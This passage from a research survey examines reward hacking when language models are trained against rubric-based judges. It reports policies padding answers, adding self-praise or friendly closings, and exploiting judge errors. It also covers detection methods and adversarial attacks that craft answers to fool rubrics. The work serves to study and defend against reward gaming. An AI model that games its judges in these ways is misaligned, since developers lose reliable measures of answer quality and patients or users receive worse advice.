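But none of the three rewards fell much when the key recommendation was deleted. One likely reason for the grouped reward is that many of the untrained model's answers already failed the relevant group, so deleting another part of it didn't lower the reward further. Grouping therefore seems to work mainly by withholding credit for isolated fragments, rather than by penalizing a missed decision.

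Better wording can also stop a model from earning credit just for naming a tool. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a rubric for advising an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who has had several falls. The repaired rubric checks whether the answer applies a risk-scoring tool correctly or just names it.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

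Suppose a group contains m criteria with a combined weight of G, in a rubric with a total weight of W. If the answer must meet them all, and its chances of meeting each one are independent, the group contributes

(G/W) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

to the average reward. The benefit of raising p₁ is then (G/W) × p₂ × … × pₘ, so it depends on how often the answer meets the rest of the group. Take four criteria worth 5 points each in a 100-point rubric. Under a weighted sum, going from never meeting one of them to always meeting it adds 5 points. With grouping, the same improvement adds 2.5 points if the policy meets each of the other three half the time, and 14.6 points if it meets each of them 90% of the time. Isolated fragments lose value, and the last missing piece of an almost complete group gains it.

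*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* builds on this idea in a method called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as one description. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into these four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing a possible emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes, from minor to life-threatening | 118 |
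| Examinations and tests to expect | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault that makes the answer fail the whole group. For example, an answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. Failure clauses can cover faults that no criterion mentions. With ProRubric, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

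ProRubric still adds up the groups' scores, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. An answer to the car accident question that fails the emergency group but passes the others scores 174/233, or 0.75. On the bicarbonate rubric, the short answer can at best tie with the long one that omits the dose, however the six positive criteria are grouped.

### Which changes reduced the damage

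The researchers trained several variants to find out what caused the fall in appropriateness. The table shows the average of three runs for each.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
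| Same criteria, single grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. Coverage also improved, so slower learning alone does not explain the gain.

Reweighting the criteria did not help, even though it tripled the weight of the critical ones. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have ended up with less than 40% of the total, and meeting any easy criterion would still have raised the score. Gunjal and colleagues also found little benefit from labeling criteria by importance. Their HealthBench score was 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them.

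An all-or-nothing rule was not essential either, since partial credit for each group and a single grade for the whole checklist both worked about as well as full ProRubric. In all the versions that helped, no criterion earned a fixed number of points by itself. The single grade is also much simpler than ProRubric, and with the larger Qwen3-8B it scored slightly higher, at 47.6 against 45.8. The weighted sum scored 29.5 and the untrained model 62.5. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that a single grade worked best overall and warned that fixed weighted sums can be brittle.

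Two other experiments suggest that the harm comes from optimizing hard against the sum. In one, a strong penalty on drifting from the original model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4 because the model learned little. In the other, a model was trained to imitate existing answers, each with the highest rubric score of six, and its appropriateness rose to 66.3. Rubric scores can therefore help select good training examples, though some of the improvement may reflect the quality of the answers the model copied.

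ProRubric still scores 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers call this a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that cover little. But ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 with the weighted sum, so the policy is still earning reward by adding material.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

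The researchers compared fields using a broader measure of appropriateness, with the same four criteria for every field. The criteria were whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids unhelpful or repetitive material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how two edits changed the weighted-sum reward before training.

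| Field | Change after weighted sum | Change after ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

A model can't satisfy most science criteria just by naming things. One, for example, requires deriving a threshold energy from a conserved quantity. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. But correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for still earned reward, and it made answers more repetitive or unfocused. Grouping the original science criteria, or grading them as a whole, recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. In science, then, changing how the scores combine was not enough, because the content of the criteria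 also mattered.

Users sometimes want a broad answer. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully a model answers scholarly questions, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1, partly because ProRubric's answers sometimes left out less common methods.

Writing is the hardest case for this explanation. The reward for adding material was almost as large as in medicine, yet the trained model's answers improved. The researchers suggest that the model may have worked new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. But when they edited answers both ways, adding similar amounts of material, they concluded that placement had little or no effect, so the improvement remains unexplained. The rubrics also differ between fields, averaging 7.5 criteria in science and 27 to 32 elsewhere. Four fields are too few to tell whether the subject or the type of rubric causes the differences in results.

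### Credit for a step whose foundation is missing

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a related flaw in weighted sums. Some criteria apply only if another condition holds. An answer shouldn't earn credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. A weighted sum counts these points anyway, which Lv and colleagues call false credit propagation. Unlike compensation, which can occur between any two criteria, it occurs only where one criterion depends on another.

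Their method, GEAR, has a language model map these dependencies before training. The judge then estimates the probability p that an answer meets each criterion. If the criterion depends on one other condition, which holds with probability q, GEAR replaces p with

p × (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps if its condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion doesn't apply without the condition. If a criterion has several conditions, GEAR multiplies p by one such factor for each.

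In the bicarbonate rubric, the criterion for showing the calculation could depend strongly on the criterion for using the right formula. Suppose the judge gives the response a 90% chance of meeting the calculation criterion but only a 10% chance of meeting the formula criterion. The weighted sum would use 0.90 for the calculation, while GEAR would use 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A strict rule that required the formula first would use 0.

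Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all three rules and tested it on 500 HealthBench prompts. GEAR scored 62.9, the weighted sum 56.7 and the strict rule 54.6. HealthBench itself adds up points, so GEAR's higher score did not come from matching the test's scoring rule. The strict rule probably did worse because it discarded valid credit whenever the judge was wrong or unsure about a prerequisite, a weakness it shares with conjunctive exams. In ProRubric, the judge gives one verdict on each group, so separate verdicts are not multiplied, which may be why grouping helped there.

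GEAR removed 96.5% of the credit for criteria whose conditions had failed. But it kept only 27% of the credit when the judge's scores indicated that the condition was met, and 65% in a smaller sample that people had labelled. People compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred GEAR's in 73% of the cases where they had a preference, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether they were medically correct.

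### Compensation or missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the damage from rubric training to what rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the scores. Each explanation fits a different failure. The rubric does ask for the bicarbonate dose, so the problem with the answer that omits it is that points from other criteria make up for the omission. When an answer adds a dangerous and unnecessary test, the problem is a missing criterion, and grouping the existing criteria can't reliably penalize the answer.

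The grouped reward is the best evidence that compensation itself does harm, because the criteria stayed the same. The single grade is weaker evidence. It penalized the needless test by 4.5 points although no criterion forbade it, so the judge seems to have applied standards outside the rubric. ProRubric is also weaker evidence, because its failure clauses add content to the rubric.

The researchers tried both remedies together by adding the general criterion about answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user. The table shows the resulting appropriateness scores. The untrained model scored 54.1.

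| Training reward | Without the general criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Single grade | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The new criterion added between 6 and 8 points in every row, and changing how the scores combine added about 10 points without the new criterion. Using both added nearly the sum of the separate gains, whereas two fixes for the same problem should have helped little more than one. This suggests that missing criteria and compensation cause largely separate damage in medicine, although the criterion's overlap with the physicians' test may inflate its gain. Even the best combination leaves a gap of 10 points, which could come from compensation between groups, faults that still go unpenalized, or the judge's mistakes.

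*Eat Your Precision* (2026) also supports the missing-criteria explanation. After training for coverage alone, answers met 15.0 percentage points more of the presence criteria but 3.2 points fewer of the absence criteria. When the objective also rewarded precision, the gain on presence criteria was nearly as large, and answers met 5.7 points more of the absence criteria.

A developer can sometimes fix the same fault either way. Lv and colleagues rewrote criteria to include their prerequisites and kept the weighted sum. This raised the average score across three benchmarks and two models from 66.5 to 70.2, slightly more than half of GEAR's improvement.

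## How can gaming be told apart from improvement?

A rising training score doesn't show that a policy's answers are improving, because the judge's mistakes and gaps in the rubric can also raise the score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on the same medical rubrics, and late in training all three earned between 96.9% and 98.0% of the available reward. When a stronger judge graded their answers to new questions, the largest model scored 28.2%, the middle one 23.2% and the smallest 16.3%.

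To find out why a rubric score rose, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the training reward. The table lists five checks, starting with the one most similar to that reward.

| Check | What it shares with the training reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge, same rubric | The criteria | Anything the rubric leaves out |
| New criteria withheld from training | The checklist format, and sometimes the judge | Habits that pay off on most checklists, such as writing more |
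| Rubric-free judge | A language model's preferences | Faults that language models tend to overlook |
| Test with known answers | Usually nothing | Poor explanations, padding and bad advice around a correct answer |
| Human experts | Usually nothing | Errors they have no time to look up |

### One policy, two judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues combined the first two checks. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps the policy answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts. GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, each graded these answers using the physicians' criteria. None of those criteria appeared in the training rubrics.

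Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

New criteria alone would not have exposed the problem. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave rose even on criteria that the policy had never trained on, so a developer who changed the criteria but kept the judge would have seen steady improvement. Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench comparisons have this weakness because they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing.

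A stronger judge's score also depends on how well the criteria capture quality. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Pro apply rubrics to pairs of answers with known human preferences. With the criteria weighted equally, people had preferred the higher-scoring answer in 78.0% of pairs on one benchmark but only 63.3% on ResearchQA, the source of the science test above, compared with 50% for guessing. An average over hundreds of prompts is more reliable than a verdict on one pair, but only if the errors don't all favour the same kind of answer.

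### What diverging scores rule out

Harsher grading by Claude or more lenient grading by GPT-4o-mini would not explain the result. If true quality is q and the judges report q + a and q + b, with a and b fixed, the gap between their scores is always b − a, so both scores rise and fall together.

Fixed error rates can't explain it either. Suppose all criteria have equal weight and an answer meets a share q of them. If a judge wrongly accepts a share e of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share m of the met ones, then

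score = (1 − m)q + e(1 − q) = e + (1 − e − m)q

As long as e and m add up to less than 1, the score rises and falls with q. Two judges with different fixed error rates could therefore give very different scores, but those scores could not move in opposite directions. If the scores do move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed as the policy's writing changed.

The curves don't show which judge that was. GPT-4o-mini may have accepted more and more criteria that the answers didn't meet. But Claude's score could also have fallen while the answers improved, for example if Claude marked down long lists and the policy began writing more of them. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't exclude this, so they also looked at the answers. Those from late in training are hard to see as an improvement, since they were largely repeated headings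 and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini alone accepted 41.5% of the positive medical criteria, while Claude alone accepted 2.5%.

### The policy with and without the rubric

Grading every checkpoint with strong judges is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. They calculate it in four steps:

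1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. For each answer, calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns with the rubric in view.
3. Calculate the same figure for the same answer with only the prompt in view.
4. Subtract the step 2 figure from the step 3 figure and average the results.

Writing ℓ for the average log-probability per token, the gap is

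Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and rubric)]

If the value for an answer is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the difference is −0.3, and a typical token is about 0.74 times as likely without the rubric. The average difference is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

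This is useful only if the rubric-guided answers are better than the ordinary ones, and the reference judges rated them better. In medicine, the untrained model received a reward of 0.75 when shown the rubric, about twice the highest reward that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without it.

In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. With the weak judge, this happened partway through training, while the weak judge's own score peaked at or near the end. Answers lengthened most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing, so growing length doesn't explain the gap's movement.

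A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops closing. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, this rule would have chosen checkpoints at most 0.13 points below the best one in reference reward, on a 100-point scale. The checkpoints the weak judge scored highest were 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best, so the rule's advantage was modest.

The gap can't show what a rubric leaves out, because it uses rubric-guided answers as its target. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but judges that weren't given a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers to the final model's.

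### Finding the start of gaming in a training log

The policy's answers during training can also provide evidence of gaming. Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with analysis tools, that searches a training log for the point where gaming began. They tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had learned to exploit an added bias. The agent could read the prompts, rubrics, answers and training scores, but not the clean reward or any description of the bias. In successful searches, it compared early and late answers, guessed what had changed, and counted how often the new behavior appeared at different steps to narrow down when it started.

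| Run | Reference step (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

Four estimates fell within the reference range, and the other two missed it by five and six steps. In total, the six estimates were 120 steps from the reference steps, compared with 198 to 420 for four general-purpose coding agents given the same files. Simpler monitors, which judged 16 checkpoints one at a time, raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and giving them the training scores didn't help.

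The agent was better at identifying when a change occurred than why. In the tone run, it attributed the change to padding the response with comments about the answer, but the judge was rewarding friendly closings, so a developer who trusted that diagnosis might fix the wrong thing.

The policy had exploited a large added bias in all six runs, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without exploitation. Gaming may also have no clear starting point. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge, the exploitation rate was already 39% at the first measurement.

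### New criteria and longer answers

Criteria withheld from training can help detect when a policy has learned the quirks of its training rubrics. They are less useful for detecting habits that raise scores on most rubrics. For example, HealthBench adds the points for the criteria an answer meets, subtracts any penalties, and divides by the total positive points available. The calculation doesn't include length, so a longer answer loses points only if a criterion penalizes something in it.

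In the strong-judge run of Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8% while the average answer grew by two-thirds. They don't adjust these scores for length, so the 9.6-point gain reflects both better answers and longer ones. The reference judges preferred the trained model on 68% of the 718 prompts without ties when they had HealthBench's criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 57% when they didn't. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of verdicts is about 0.21, which is low, but above the near-zero figure for the rubrics from the training data.

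Some chat benchmarks correct for length or style. In Liu and Wang's experiment, a style correction reduced the policy's gain on Arena-Hard from 9.1 points to 2.5. For HealthBench, a developer could instruct the untrained model to write answers as long as the trained model's and then compare their scores. If the untrained model scored 27% at that length, for example, only about 4 of the 9.6 points could be credited to training.

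Correcting for length can go too far, because a longer answer may contain something the reader needs. It also leaves other problems in place, since shorter answers were barely more appropriate in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

### Judges without a rubric, and tests without a judge

Rubric-free judges have their own preferences, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two of them gave opposite verdicts on the same science answers. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with physicians as judges. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors chose between pairs of answers about hospital patients without knowing which model wrote which, and the five models then judged the same pairs.

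When both doctors in a specialty agreed, the models matched their choice 69% to 86% of the time in family medicine but only 43% to 78% of the time in orthopaedics. Kappa was close to zero for all five models in orthopaedics, partly because the surgeons nearly always preferred the same system. GPT-5 was the least accurate model in both specialties, and it always chose its own answer when that was one of the two options.

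This kind of favouritism can't explain why Mahmoud and colleagues' reference judges preferred the untrained model, since both answers came from Qwen models and none of the judges was a Qwen model. But the judges often disagreed. All three picked the same winner, both with and without the rubric, on only 255 of 500 prompts.

A test with known answers avoids these preferences. Nagar and colleagues also trained a smaller model, MedGemma-4B, whose score on rubrics for new cases rose from 27.0% to 63.4%. Its accuracy on DDXPlus, a diagnosis test, fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. The paper's text describes gains on every benchmark, but its results table includes this fall. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on both measures. Each known-answer test used only 200 questions, so small differences mean little, but a 10-point fall is a warning sign, and it was not visible in the rubric score.

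A steady or rising score is less informative than a falling one, because a model can name the right condition and still put the advice to call an ambulance after three pages of text.

### How well reference judges match people

Mahmoud and colleagues used three reference judges from different companies, which should make them less likely to share mistakes. Each judge matched the majority verdict of the other two 95% to 97% of the time, but the judges agreed less with medical and scientific experts, with macro-F1 scores of about 80 out of 100. If judges made independent mistakes on a fifth of their verdicts, any two would disagree about a third of the time. Agreement among judges and agreement with experts were measured differently and on different answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. Counting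 only criteria that all three judges rejected did not bring the verdicts closer to the experts', with macro-F1 scores of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science.

Experts disagree too. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about the same answers and criteria. The benchmark's judge model scored 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other, where 1 is perfect. The hardest cases often involved plausible answers that left something unstated, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that their training judges gave credit for unstated content, one of the three kinds of mistake they identified.

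*MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online medical consultations, found that physicians were more willing than judge models to give credit for positive criteria. Doctors might therefore allow some of the credits counted as exploitation. That would lower the estimated rate of gaming, but it wouldn't explain why the rate rose during training with the weak judge and stayed flat with the strong one.

### Physicians compare models before and after training

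Two studies from 2026 had physicians compare a model trained with rubrics to the model it started from. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations in which another model played the patient. Clinicians who didn't know which model was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. They favoured it in 90.7% of cases for how completely it gathered information and in 75.3% for how appropriate its treatment plan was.

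This is strong evidence that the trained model was better, but its reward differed from a typical prompt-specific checklist. A judge graded every consultation on the same 26 scales, using facts about the case such as the true diagnosis. The penalty for serious safety failures could be as large as the score for a perfect consultation. The result shows training on a detailed rubric can produce gains that doctors recognize, at least when the reward also penalizes dangerous mistakes.

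Nagar and colleagues used a separate rubric for each case. A language model wrote it using information about what the patient's doctors did next, which the policy never received. The orthopaedic surgeons preferred the final model to the original Qwen3-8B in 89.5% of comparisons, and the family doctors preferred it in 62.7%. However, the researchers had made the final model by merging the trained model's parameters with those of the original. Rubric training alone raised the score on new cases from 75.3% to 78.0%, and merging raised it to 84.9%, so the physicians' preference can't be credited to rubric training alone.

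Doctors' individual comparisons are also noisy. For *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians chose between answers to 7,034 medical prompts, and all three agreed on only 55.2% of them. Two physicians therefore agreed about 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement arises because doctors want different things from an answer. The surgeons in Nagar and colleagues' study valued exhaustive lists, and one said that "missing something is medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the answer first, and they wanted fewer tests because hospitals have limited resources. A policy that learned to list every possibility would look much improved to the surgeons but only slightly improved to the family doctors.

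## Which changes to rubrics and training reduce the gaming?

A developer who finds that a policy is gaming its rubric can reword the criteria, change how they are checked, or adjust what the reward counts over the course of training. All three have reduced the gaming in experiments, but none has eliminated it.

### Attacking a rubric to find its loopholes

One way to find the loopholes in a rubric is to have a language model search for them. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, did this with general rubrics rather than prompt-specific ones. They tested each criterion in three steps:

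1. An attacker model reads the criterion and writes 500 prompts with answers meant to score highly while violating its intent.
2. A judge scores each answer on that criterion from 0 to 10.
3. A third model, the verifier, decides whether each answer that scored 7 or more really exploits the criterion. It sees neither the score nor the attacker's strategy.

An attack succeeds if the answer gets the high score and the verifier confirms the exploit. Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods. Five derive criteria from people's choices between answers, while the sixth, AgentEval, starts from a task description. The table shows results for HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha for three judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

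| Method that produced the rubric | Agreement between judges | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.81 | 29.5% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.81 | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 0.76 | 53.1% |
| CritiQ | 0.75 | 54.0% |
| PReMISE | 0.72 | 54.0% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.61 | 31.6% |

The judges agreed equally well on the first two rubrics, but attacks on the second succeeded more than twice as often. They agreed least on Auto-Rubric's criteria, which were among the hardest to exploit. Judges that agree are reading a criterion the same way, so the same misleading answer may fool them all. Auto-Rubric's low attack success rate is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because on another dataset its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts, which left the attacker little to exploit.

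Precise wording can also make a criterion easier to attack. One PReMISE criterion requires an answer to draw its claims from reported evidence or established mechanisms. An attacker can fill an answer with citations and technical vocabulary while making unsupported claims. Roy and colleagues argue that a vague criterion such as "helpfulness" offers no such target. Prompt-specific rubrics are even more precise, but how easy they are to attack depends on whether a criterion specifies what evidence looks like, such as citations, or the correct content, such as about 150 mEq of bicarbonate.

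To repair a criterion, Roy and colleagues gave a language model examples of answers that the judge had scored wrongly. The model could make seven kinds of edit, such as naming something that should earn no credit, capping the score when a certain fault appears, or splitting a criterion in two. They kept an edit only if fewer attacks succeeded on data set aside for this check and the judges' scores stayed as reliable as before.

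Across four datasets, these edits cut successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.52. Without the limit on reliability, successful attacks fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.49. The repaired rubrics were harder to exploit but no better at predicting which answers people preferred, with 64.9% accuracy compared with 65.0% before.

The verifier makes mistakes too. In a check of 42 high-scoring answers, it labelled 22 as exploits, and at least two of the three human annotators agreed with it on 16 of those. Roy and colleagues did not train a policy with the repaired rubrics, so their effect on reinforcement learning is unknown.

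*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on the checker. In that study, language models wrote rubrics for tasks that push towards a conclusion the evidence doesn't support, so an honest answer has to point out the problem. Across eleven rubric generators, attacks succeeded on between 8% and 26% of 150 tasks. For one generator, the researchers then kept 45 rubrics, the attacks and the judge's scores fixed and changed only the set-up of the final check. The success rate was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the set-up. A fall measured with one verifier throughout, like the one in *PReMISE*, is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

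### Attack and repair for each prompt

Developers who need thousands of prompt-specific rubrics usually have a language model write them, but these rubrics are weaker than ones written by people. In *RubricBench* (2026), model judges compared answers using either a rubric they had generated from the instruction or one that people had written. They did worse with their own rubrics, and extra computation during judging did not close the gap. A model that has overlooked a requirement may need new evidence, rather than more computation, to notice it.

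Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, supply that evidence by attacking each rubric before training starts. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but still fail the user. If the answer earns full marks, a quality judge that hasn't seen the rubric checks whether the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the faulty answer now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

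In one example, the user asks about the capital of France, and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris and places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics by measuring how often the better of two answers got the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, this happened 70.1% of the time with rubrics that a model wrote in one pass, and 74.0% with rubrics refined by comparing strong answers, the method of Zhang and colleagues in *Chasing the Tail*. Attack and repair raised the figure to 77.1%. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, so the gain did not come from making the list much longer.

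Accuracy depended on the attacker both writing an actual answer and deliberately making it faulty. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that passed the rubric without trying to make them bad. A described fault may not exist, and an answer with no serious fault reveals little about what the rubric overlooks.

They then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 everyday prompts. The table shows how often judges preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model.

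| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | Corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.7% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| Written in one pass | 32.9% | 30.2% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| Refined on strong answers | 40.0% | 31.9% | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| Attacked and repaired | 39.6% | 33.6% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

The last two kinds of rubric score equally well before the benchmarks correct for length and style, but attack and repair scores higher afterwards. It gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across the three models. However, much of its success also comes from length, since its gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 12 points to 5 after the correction.

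Results on the hardest HealthBench prompts are more encouraging. Repaired rubrics raised the same model's communication score from 52.7 to 56.3, while refined rubrics lowered it to 51.2. Completeness rose with both kinds of rubrics. Rubric training often makes answers more complete but less readable, so the gains in both completeness and communication with repaired rubrics suggest less padding.

This is indirect evidence about gaming. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not compare a training judge's scores with a stronger judge's as training progressed, and their runs lasted only about 47 steps (three passes over 2,000 prompts in batches of 128). In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the stronger judge's score did not start to fall until step 200 or later.

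### Leaving definite answers to a program

Rewording a criterion does not help if the judge then misapplies it. Yu and colleagues, whose model answers questions about images, use a judge only for criteria that need interpretation. If a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number, a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. On the bicarbonate rubric, a program could compare the recommended dose with 150 mEq, but a judge would still have to decide whether the answer explains why a partial correction comes first.

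The model that extracts the value from the response is never shown the correct value, because it could copy that value even when the response doesn't contain it. Neither route includes the image, because a judge that can see it might work out the answer and credit the response with it. The program also may not check a yes/no opinion from the extracting model, because the result would still be a judge's verdict, even though it would look like a calculation.

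To look for weaknesses, Yu and colleagues constructed 1,000 bad responses of four kinds and measured how often the system gave undeserved credit.

| Kind of response | With program checks | Without program checks | Correct values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the system | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

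All three versions were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only ordinary responses would have seen almost no difference.

Definite criteria could still be gamed when a program checked them. Responses written to fool the system gained undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria checked by a program, compared with 13.7% of those left to the judge. The two kinds of criteria differ in other ways too, so these rates don't show that a judge would have done better on the definite ones. The program's comparison is exact, but a language model supplies the value, and that model can be misled. Some checks, such as counting letters, don't need a language model.

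Programs could check about 61% of the criteria in this study, which used tasks such as reading charts and counting objects. The share would probably be much lower for medical advice or essays.

### Vetoes and criteria against self-praise

Developers can penalize a trick once they know about it, but if the reward is a weighted sum, a small penalty may not outweigh the points the trick gains. If self-praise gets the judge to accept a 5-point criterion and incurs a 2-point penalty, the policy still gains 3 points. A veto avoids this by multiplying the whole reward by zero whenever the trick appears.

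The 2025 papers that first reported such tricks also introduced defences. Huang and colleagues built their filter to catch flattery and self-praise. Mahmoud and colleagues report that He and colleagues proposed extra criteria against gaming, and according to Yang, Guo and colleagues, this method appends the same negative criteria to every rubric. He and colleagues' reward was all-or-nothing, so a response that failed any added criterion received no reward.

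Yu and colleagues veto responses for problems of form as well as for missing essential criteria. A response receives no reward if it gets stuck repeating itself, mixes languages or exceeds the length limit.

A veto works only against faults that someone has anticipated. A rule against self-praise would not have stopped the friendly closings that some of Wang and colleagues' policies learned. Pearson had the same problem with essay templates, which students replaced after each update to its detector. Like other all-or-nothing rules, a veto also magnifies the judge's mistakes.

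### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues change which criteria count, not how they are worded. They argue that a rubric is easy to exploit partly because it stays the same. Many criteria in their training data were general, such as "well-organized", and recurred across prompts. A policy that learns an easy way to satisfy such a criterion gets the reward at every step and on many prompts.

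The Rubric Dropout method removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, keeping at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that an answer meets. Because the selection changes at each step, a trick aimed at one criterion raises the reward only some of the time.

All the answers to a prompt must be scored on the same selection of criteria, because GRPO learns by comparing them. Suppose two identical answers meet the first three criteria of a six-item rubric and fail the other three. If the reward counted only the first three criteria for one answer and only the last three for the other, they would score 1 and 0. GRPO would then reinforce the first answer and discourage the second.

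Random removal reduces every answer's average lead over its group by the same proportion, which GRPO's scaling of rewards largely cancels out. It also makes some leads less steady than others. If an answer leads its group's average by gₖ points on criterion k, and each criterion has an independent chance f of dropping out, the standard deviation of its total lead is

√(f(1 − f)(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₖ²))

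One answer might lead by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f at 0.5, both lead by an average of 2 points. The first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. The model should therefore learn tricks that satisfy one criterion more slowly than broad improvements.

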